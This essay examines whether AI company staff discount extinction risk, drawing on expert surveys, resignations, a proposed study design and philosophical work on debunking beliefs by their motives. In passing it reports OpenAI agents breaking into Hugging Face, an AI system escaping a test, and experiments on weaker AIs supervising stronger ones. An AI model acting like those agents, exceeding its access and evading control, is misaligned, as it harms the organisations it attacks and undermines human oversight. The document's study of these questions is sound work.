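Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, four differently worded questions produced similar answers, though one had a median of 10%.

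The next round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its participants had answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. On average, they gave about an 18% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power; the median was 10%. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more.

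Ruth's 10% is therefore an ordinary estimate in her field. If nearly all AI researchers had talked themselves into thinking the risk was negligible, these numbers would be much lower. However, the survey provides little evidence about the people most suspected of doing this. The people who ran it think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants. The results mostly provide a baseline from researchers outside those companies.

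The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because researchers revised their estimates as AI improved. Over the same period, the year by which they thought machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. But the rounds sampled different people, and respondents tend to give round numbers. In the 2024 round, 51% of participants gave a figure of at least 10%. If only 49% had, the median would have been lower, perhaps still 5%.

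Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 round framed the question about extinction. AI Impacts replied that each respondent had answered two versions of the question. The wording matters less for comparing insiders with outsiders than for estimating whether the risk is 5% or 10%, because a leading question would probably push both groups in the same direction.

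The low response rate is a bigger concern. In 2023, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but within each group, people who worry about AI may still have been more willing to answer the survey.

The surveyed researchers also said what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If the same people gave both sets of answers, at least 17% of them (51% minus 34%) put the risk at 10% or more and still didn't prefer a slower pace. That resembles knowing acceptance, although some of them may have doubted that going slower would make AI safer.

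AI Impacts collected these answers well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the survey can't show how researchers reacted to the break-in. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, and almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The earlier survey's figure was 34%, but the questions differed. A random sample of 103 people would also have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the two results give no clear sign of a change.

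### Comparing insiders with outsiders

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) grouped participants by type of work. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at one large AI conference, and about 10% responded. His 111 participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. On the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57, and safety researchers 1.57.

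The gap between industry and academia is in the direction that discounting predicts, but it is small. By Field's percentages, at most 18 of his participants worked in industry, and a difference of 0.3 could easily be due to chance in a group that small. "Industry" also included engineers with no connection to the companies trying to build superintelligence. People in industry disagreed more than either of the other groups with the claim that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, which counts against the idea that they resent caution.

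Field suspects that ignorance explains much of the disagreement. Only 21% of participants knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The more familiar people were with it, the less they thought others overstated the risk, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). An engineer who has never encountered the main argument for danger may think the risk is low without any motive distorting that estimate. But people's attitudes could also affect how much they learn, since those who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and those who would rather not worry can avoid it.

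He also randomly gave each participant one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes' reading shouldn't change an expert's mind much, so this result is weak evidence of stubbornness.

Experts were more optimistic than the general public in one survey and more pessimistic in another. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2025 found that 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to Portfolio. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel that answered questions in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion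 in damage. Members of the public gave a 35% chance.

Pew's and the Institute's results are compatible if experts expect more from AI than the public does, both good and bad. Taken alone, Pew's result might suggest that experts underestimate danger, and the Institute's that the public does. In terms of Ruth's sum, Pew's question combines the value of success with the probability of failure, so the answers can't be used to distinguish knowing acceptance from discounting.

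The panel's experts estimated the chance of a larger catastrophe by 2100, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

These conditional forecasts matter because insiders seem to expect faster progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers at leading companies and universities, in which the academics were more sceptical that AI would start improving itself explosively. Suppose an academic gives rapid progress a 20% chance and otherwise expects slow progress. Using the panel's figures, her overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. By the same calculation, a company researcher who gives rapid progress a 60% chance should say 6.8%. If he also says 3.6%, a survey that compares only overall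 estimates would show the two agreeing, and would miss that his estimate is about half the risk implied by his own view of AI's progress.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, and people disagreed far more within groups than between them. This is some evidence against the idea that AI company employees share a distinctive worldview. But the forecasts were about growth and jobs, and an employee could have sensible views on those and still be unable to think clearly about whether her own project might kill everyone.

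For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, another of its projects, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly people with a record of accurate forecasting, gave 0.12%. Because of how the participants were chosen, this gap doesn't measure how far apart typical experts and forecasters are.

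None of these surveys measured participants' sense of purpose or calling alongside their risk estimates, so even a clear gap in those estimates between company staff and everyone else would not show whether the cause was meaning, money or something else.

### Resignations and staff letters

Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 doesn't fit the discounting account very well. He left so that he could speak freely about the danger, so he was already worried before he went, and leaving mainly changed what he could say. He was also 75 and had much less of a career to lose than a 30-year-old researcher.

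Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. If he is right, his former colleagues aren't discounting the risk. Yet according to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, he also warned that the industry has not internalised the "civilizational stakes". An engineer can sincerely put the risk at 10% when asked and still plan her week as though it were zero, which none of the three explanations in the table quite describes.

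Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, said that month that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). This was two months after the Hugging Face break-in, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the break-in changed his mind.

Some people who stay at AI labs are as alarmed as those who leave. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a period. If working at a lab reliably lowered people's estimates, the former employee would probably give the higher figure. But two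 people are too few to settle the question, and their estimates rest on different assumptions.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that he puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Both men think the danger is serious, but they disagree about where they can do the most good.

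Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and too many came from safety teams. A safety researcher's job is more valuable if AI is dangerous, so the wish to matter might raise her estimate of the danger.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 staff signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and most of them stayed in their jobs. That is many more people than the few who resigned, and someone who thought the danger was imaginary would have had little reason to sign. But the letter doesn't show why the signatories stayed. They may accept the remaining risk, hope to make their companies safer, need the money, or be waiting for their shares. Signing alongside a thousand colleagues is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. And the letter is not evidence about the staff who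 didn't sign, who are the most likely to be discounting the danger.

Dramatic cases are memorable, but they do little to decide between the three explanations, because all three allow for them. Suppose ten of a company's 2,000 employees resign over safety in a year. They might have stopped discounting the risk. They might have accepted it until new evidence raised their estimates above what they would tolerate. Or they might have earned enough money to act on their conscience. The same ten resignations could occur whether the other 1,990 employees were sincere, frightened or greedy.

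### Who joins, what they know and what they can say

Even a large, well-run survey of lab staff would face three problems. One is that the most worried people may never join, as with the graduates who turned down Ruth's company. Resignations have the same effect. If 100 employees have an average risk estimate of 10%, and the ten most worried, who all say 40%, resign, the average among those who remain falls to about 6.7%. A newspaper comparing surveys from before and after the resignations could report that the company had become more optimistic, although nobody had changed their mind.

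Staff may also know things that outsiders don't, because they test models before release and see which safety methods fail. Of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use, which would widen this gap. A new employee whose risk estimate falls from 10% to 5% may have deceived herself, or she may have seen good results that she isn't allowed to publish. Unpublished bad results could likewise raise an employee's estimate.

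The third problem is that people don't always say what they think. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. The evidence is unclear on whether employees give lower estimates of existential risk in public than in private, as one would expect. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* pointed out that three earlier surveys had produced notably lower estimates, though all four were anonymous, so anonymity doesn't reliably produce high estimates. But the surveys had reached different people. To find out whether staff hold back, researchers would need to ask the same people both publicly and anonymously, or randomly split one group and ask half each way.

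### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could help separate discounting from selection by recording people's risk estimates when a leading AI company offers them a job and asking again two years later. An independent team could learn more by asking every six months, whether or not people took the job, and continuing for two years after anyone left. It could then distinguish employees who change their minds from worried employees who resign. The questions would have to name a precise outcome and date, such as human extinction by 2050, and the company should never see individual answers.

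Each time, the team would also ask for the highest risk at which the participant would still want the project to go ahead. Ruth's limit was 9.1% when she valued success at 10 points and 16.7% when she valued it at 20. If she joins and her estimate falls from 10% to 5% while her limit stays at 9.1%, discounting is the more likely explanation. If her estimate stays at 10% and her limit rises to 16.7%, she has come to accept the risk.

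To find out whether the search for significance was responsible for the discounting, the team would give people psychologists' questionnaires on purpose and mattering before they joined. If it was, those who scored highest should discount most. The team would also record how much of each person's wealth was in company shares. Share sales would be especially useful, since they reduce an employee's financial interest without changing the evidence about AI. If an employee's estimate rises soon after she sells, and the estimates of colleagues who kept their shares don't, her financial interest was probably lowering it.

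Private knowledge is harder to control for. Ideally, people who declined the offer would receive the same confidential briefings as new staff, but few companies would agree to that. Instead, the team could show everyone the same new papers, some reassuring and some alarming, and ask how convincing they found them. Kunda used a similar method with women who drank a lot of coffee. If employees became more critical of the alarming papers after they joined, and people who had declined the offer did not, that would suggest bias. Employees might still have confidential results that give them good reason to doubt a paper, so the team should also ask them to rate its methods separately from its conclusion.

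Companies could also help by assigning start dates at random, such as January for half of the people who accepted and July for the other half. The two groups would be alike in their ambitions and initial worries, so a difference between them in June would be an effect of working there. This comparison would not detect any change that began as soon as people accepted the offer, so the team would still need to study those who declined.

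To encourage honest answers, the team could have each participant privately roll a die before answering whether she thinks the risk is above 10%. She must say yes on a one and no on a six, and otherwise she tells the truth, so nobody, including the researchers, can tell whether a particular yes was sincere. If 40% say yes, about 35% of the group actually believe the risk is above 10%, because (0.40 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 0.35. If only 20% of a randomly chosen comparison group said yes under their own names, staff were probably underreporting this belief in public.

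The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose the changes in individuals' estimates over two years have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The team would then need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in average change between people who joined and people who declined. At the 10% response rate that both Field and AI Impacts had, the team would have to invite nearly 8,000 people, so it would probably need the companies' help to recruit them.

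## Whether explaining a belief by its meaning discredits optimists as well as pessimists

People on both sides of the argument about AI explain their opponents' beliefs by what the opponents gain from holding them. Critics of people who expect catastrophe say that the belief makes those people important. Someone who thinks AI may soon kill everyone has a mission, friends who share it and a chance to help save the world, so the critics conclude that her warnings deserve less trust.

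### Andreessen's cult argument

Andreessen made a well-known version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published in June 2023. He argues that a machine can't want to kill anyone. He grants that questioning people's motives isn't enough, but then questions his opponents' motives, which he says he would not normally do.

He repeats von Neumann's remark about Oppenheimer to suggest that AI builders who warn about their own work are boasting. He advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words". He also writes that professional AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and compares them to the bootleggers who profited when America banned alcohol in the 1920s, and sincere believers to the Baptists who wanted the ban.

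He also calls AI risk a cult and says it fits Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society. As he describes it, believers see the arrival of AI as the upheaval and think only dramatic measures, such as banning it or bombing data centres, can prevent disaster. They expect a small, devoted group to bring this about, and everyone to at least admit afterwards that the group was right. He adds that California has produced thousands of cults, many of them harmless, and that some may give alienated people a home.

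The scholar of religion Robert Geraci had described a similar pattern years earlier, but among optimists. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he studied writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who hoped people would one day upload their minds and live on in machines. Geraci compared their hopes with ancient Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. In both, believers feel out of place in the present world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and look forward to new bodies suited to it.

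Andreessen's own manifesto drew the same charge a few months after his essay. An article on the Genetic Literacy Project's site calls it a "religious catechism".

A belief can resemble a religious prophecy and still be true. In 1939 Leo Szilard thought that a new weapon could transform war, that only a drastic government effort could prevent disaster, and that very few people understood this. He would have met most of Andreessen's criteria, and he was right about the weapon.

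### The same argument about builders

With small changes, the argument against people who expect catastrophe becomes an argument against builders.

| | Someone who expects catastrophe | A builder who expects success |
|---|---|---|
| What the belief offers | She can help save humanity | She can help cure disease or create humanity's heir |
| The cause | She thinks the danger is great because she wants to matter | She thinks the danger is small because she wants to matter |
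| No link with the truth | She would think so however safe AI was | She would think so however dangerous AI was |
| Conclusion | Her warnings deserve less trust | Her reassurances deserve less trust |

Only the claim about the cause differs much between the two columns, and the difference favours the builder. Someone who wants to matter by saving the world needs the world to be in danger, so she has a direct reason to overestimate the risk. A builder can matter whether the risk is 1% or 20%, as long as AI is powerful. Ruth, for example, accepted her job once she valued success more highly, without lowering her 10% estimate of the risk.

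A builder's wish for a low estimate of the risk may come less from wanting to matter than from not wanting to see herself as a villain, as Kulveit suggests, or from the value of her shares. None of the surveys of AI researchers measured how much they wanted to matter, so the claim that this desire shapes their beliefs is a guess about both optimists and pessimists.

### What it takes for a cause to undermine a belief

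The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) cites the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if this were true, anyone rejecting his views would still have to find a flaw in his reasons for them. Similarly, a lonely person who found friends through AI safety may still have an excellent argument.

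But Kahane thinks the cause of a belief sometimes affects whether it is justified. Someone who realised she had formed a belief by tossing a coin couldn't justifiably keep it. A debunking argument needs the premises that a particular process explains the belief and that this process doesn't track the truth.

The first premise is very demanding, because the process has to explain the belief so fully that it leaves no room for good reasons. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this doesn't count against the theory of relativity. If a wish to matter led Ruth to study AI risk, it is like Einstein's lack of musical talent, but if the wish determined which papers she found convincing, it is more like the coin.

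People can also have good reasons for keeping a belief they first adopted for bad ones. A student might join an AI safety group because she has a crush on one of its members, and still believe years later that AI is dangerous because she has worked through the arguments. Kahane would accept this as a defence, unless her wish to stay in the group also influenced which arguments she found convincing.

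He notes that reasons eventually run out, especially in disputes about value, and that people then have to rely on intuition. Debunking is most powerful in these cases. Sutton's pride in designed minds and the conviction that nothing could be worse than the end of humanity may both rest on little more than intuition. If vanity fully explained such an intuition, the person who has it might have no other reason to offer.

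White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with a belief whose cause is also a good reason to hold it. He thinks his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Likewise, if a researcher thinks AI is dangerous because she watched a system escape from a test, the cause of her belief also supports it.

According to Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), White doubts that irrelevant causes are a special problem and thinks they trouble us only because of other worries, such as the discovery that equally intelligent people disagree with us. On this view, a critic who points to Ruth's ambition would also have to show, for instance, that equally well-informed people without it disagree with her.

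Vavova disagrees, because she thinks the cause of a belief can itself be evidence of error. She imagines an experiment in which you read some data and conclude that pet therapy helps sick elderly people. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to make half the participants misread the data, but they won't say whether you were one of them. You can't argue that you must have read the data correctly because pet therapy works. There is now a 50% chance that you misread the data, so you should be less confident. It's possible that the experimenters saw hidden images too, but they have no reason to think they did.

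Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. So an engineer can't use her belief that AI is safe to show that ambition didn't mislead her, nor can a campaigner use her belief that AI is deadly to show that her sense of mission didn't. But neither has to change her mind just because she *might* be biased. That would take evidence that she probably is, and Kunda's experiments on caffeine provide only a little.

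One of Vavova's cases resembles the situation of people who work on AI. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard largely on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true because of their meaning and statements true because of the facts. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen had considered the two universities equally good, so he had no reason to assume that the Harvard philosophers were the ones who were mistaken.

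Suppose Ruth and her equally able friend Hana both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. They toss a coin for two jobs, and Ruth goes to an AI company and Hana to a safety charity. Three years later Ruth says 5% and Hana says 20%. Unless one of them can show that her job gave her better evidence, both should become less confident. Real people seldom choose jobs this way, so a difference between the estimates of staff at two organisations may only reflect who applied to work there.

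Selection can also make a consensus weaker evidence. Kahane cites the philosopher Tim Mulgan on the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked. Most philosophers think it refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates are not convinced, but few of them become philosophers. Agreement among safety researchers that AI is dangerous, or among a company's engineers that it isn't, may similarly reflect who lost interest or never applied.

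Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational conclusion, so learning that your school or community influenced which one you reached needn't always worry you. The evidence about AI is so vague that estimates of 5% and 20% may both be reasonable. Vavova replies that people can still break their own standards. An engineer does this if she checks alarming papers more strictly than reassuring ones.

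Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that learning what influenced a belief can be worrying without justifying giving the belief up, and that the believer then has a practical reason to address the worry. Ruth, for example, could ask Hana to choose her reading for a month.

### How far a motive should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks the risk from a new AI system is equally likely to be high or low. A neutral expert would call the risk low 90% of the time when it is low, and mistakenly call it low 30% of the time when it is high. If the expert says the risk is low, the probability that it is low rises from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

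A builder who wants the risk to be low might call it low 98% of the time when it is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Her reassurance would then raise the probability of low risk only to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.70), or about 58%. Her warning would be much stronger evidence. She would call the risk high 30% of the time when it is high and only 2% of the time when it is low, so a warning would raise the probability of high risk to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%, compared with about 88% for a warning from the neutral expert.

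If the listener had first taken the builder for a neutral expert, he would have moved to 75%. When he learns about her motive, he should drop to 58%. If she would have said the same thing whatever the facts were, he should return to 50%, where he started, but go no lower. Her reassurance would be evidence of danger only if builders were more likely to reassure people when the risk was high. Kahane likewise says that a debunking argument can show that someone isn't justified in believing a claim, but not that the claim is false.

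The same reasoning applies in reverse to a campaigner who wants the risk to be high. Suppose she would warn people 98% of the time when it is high and 70% when it is low. Her warning then raises the probability of high risk only from 50% to 58%. But if she said that a particular system was safe, the probability of low risk would rise to 94%.

### The size of the stakes and their direction

Money usually gives builders a reason to call the risk low, but a wish to matter can be a reason to call it either low or high. Someone can matter far more by building an AI that cures every disease, or by stopping one that would kill everyone, than by slightly improving a search engine. The motive therefore encourages both optimists and pessimists to believe that AI will be transformative. If it distorts anyone's beliefs, that shared belief is the first one to doubt.

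Andreessen shares that belief. He accuses builders of inflating the importance of their work, but in the same essay he calls AI "quite possibly the most important – and best – thing our civilization has ever created". He also writes that how AI is allowed to operate may matter more than anything else ever has. If a wish for importance discredits other people's warnings, it also discredits his claims.

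Listeners may be persuaded when bitter opponents agree that AI will change everything. Suppose a listener starts at even odds and hears this from one optimist and one pessimist. If both were as reliable as the neutral expert and made their mistakes independently, their agreement would raise the probability to 90%. If both want their work to matter, and would call AI transformative 98% of the time when it is and 70% of the time when it isn't, the probability rises only to about 66%. It should rise even less if they read the same papers and move in the same social circles.

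The wish to matter also makes a builder's warning weaker evidence. In the example, her warning raised the probability of high risk to 94% because warning people was against her interests, so she would almost never do it falsely. But a warning can also make her work sound momentous. If that leads her to call the risk high 40% of the time when it is high and 20% of the time when it is low, her warning raises the probability only to 67%.

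| Speaker | Chance that the risk is low after she calls it low | Chance that the risk is high after she calls it high |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 75% | 88% |
| Builder who wants to reassure people | 58% | 94% |
| Builder who also gains importance by warning them | 57% | 67% |

Andreessen is therefore right to suspect that builders' warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, but 67% is still well above 50%. His advice to watch their actions is also sensible. A warning is harder to dismiss as boasting when the company also delays training its next model by six weeks, as Anthropic did in 2026, although a short delay may be good publicity.

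### Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's motives

Outsiders can check for themselves how capable AI is, because whether a system completes a task doesn't depend on whether its maker hopes to be remembered for centuries. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen compared AI to a toaster and asked how we would know when we were getting into a danger zone. Most people then knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions, but three years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

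Whether or not those agents wanted anything, they did something no household appliance has done. Suppose a listener would have given such a break-in by 2026 a 60% chance if AI is going to be transformative, and a 20% chance if it is going to remain an ordinary technology. If he began at even odds, the event should raise his probability that AI will be transformative to 75%. The neutral expert's testimony would have raised it by the same amount, but he can weigh the break-in without asking what anyone stood to gain.

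Test scores can provide similar evidence, but outsiders should choose the questions and run the tests, because a company can choose to publish only its favorable scores. The tests should also cover real work, since a system might pass every exam and still have little effect on the economy.

If AI keeps improving on such tests, a wish to matter becomes a poor explanation of why people expect it to be transformative. But a more capable AI could still do good or harm. An agent that can break into a company's systems might also help the company find weaknesses in them before criminals do.

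Evidence about whether optimists or pessimists are right has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of whether people can control systems more capable than their supervisors. The break-in is some evidence that control can fail, though it was very far from extinction. In an early test, Max Tegmark and his students had weaker AIs supervise stronger ones in games. Tegmark wants companies to be more careful, but anyone who distrusts his motives can repeat the games.

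### Whether builders deserve more suspicion

Even if a wish to matter affects both sides, builders may deserve less trust because they have far more money at stake. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip describes Connor, a billionaire who sincerely believes that income tax is theft and can give sophisticated arguments for this. The belief serves Connor's interests so well that they probably influenced his reasoning, and Worsnip thinks he should become less confident once he realises this.

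Greg Brockman, whose stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, would have a similar reason to be wary of any thought that the company's work is safe. As Andreessen says, safety researchers also earn a living from their views. But a researcher earning, say, $200,000 a year would need about 150,000 years to earn as much as Brockman's stake. Bias probably doesn't grow in proportion to the money, since a salary that pays the mortgage can influence people too.

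The direction of the financial incentive matters more than the amount. A founder's shares gain value if people believe AI is powerful and safe, and may lose value if governments decide it is powerful and dangerous. Builders' financial interest is therefore a better reason to distrust their reassurances in particular than their wish to matter is.

Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm invests in AI companies. If readers should consider the salaries of people who warn about AI, they should consider his investments as well. He also wanted to influence politics. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

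Worsnip adds that people like beliefs that spare them a hard choice. One of his examples is a socialist politician who supports trade barriers to protect workers at home and conveniently believes, contrary to many economists, that these barriers don't hurt the world's poorest people. An investor who thinks AI is profitable, safe and certain to save lives never has to choose between profit and safety, and a campaigner who thinks AI is useless and deadly never has to weigh its possible cures against its dangers. Both should be suspicious of how well their beliefs fit together.

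Builders expose everyone else to danger, while most people who warn about AI don't. This moral difference doesn't make a builder's estimate of the risk less accurate, but it affects how much evidence she should have before acting on it. You can be 75% sure that a new drug is safe and still think the manufacturer shouldn't be allowed to sell it yet.

Hinton left Google to warn freely about AI, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. People rarely give up a good job for a belief they don't hold, so these departures are strong evidence of sincerity. They are much weaker evidence that the warnings are right, because followers of false prophets have given up far more. Sacrifice can also bring significance, since someone who resigns may gain more respect from people who share her worries than she had in her job. Many others who warn about AI have given up nothing to do so, and some run AI companies.

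Sceptics who expect little from AI have motives too, so siding with them isn't automatically the neutral position for someone who finds both optimists and pessimists self-important. A translator who has spent twenty years learning her trade has good reason to hope that the machines are overrated. A commentator can enjoy being calm when everyone else is not, and anyone who expects little from AI doesn't have to change her plans. These motives don't show that the sceptics are wrong.

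Another of Worsnip's characters is a religious philosopher who argues that irrelevant influences on a belief don't matter, a convenient view for her because it protects her faith. Suspecting other people's motives can be just as convenient. If you decide that your opponents only want to feel important, or that they suffer from ressentiment, as Andreessen later claimed, you have an excuse not to answer their arguments.
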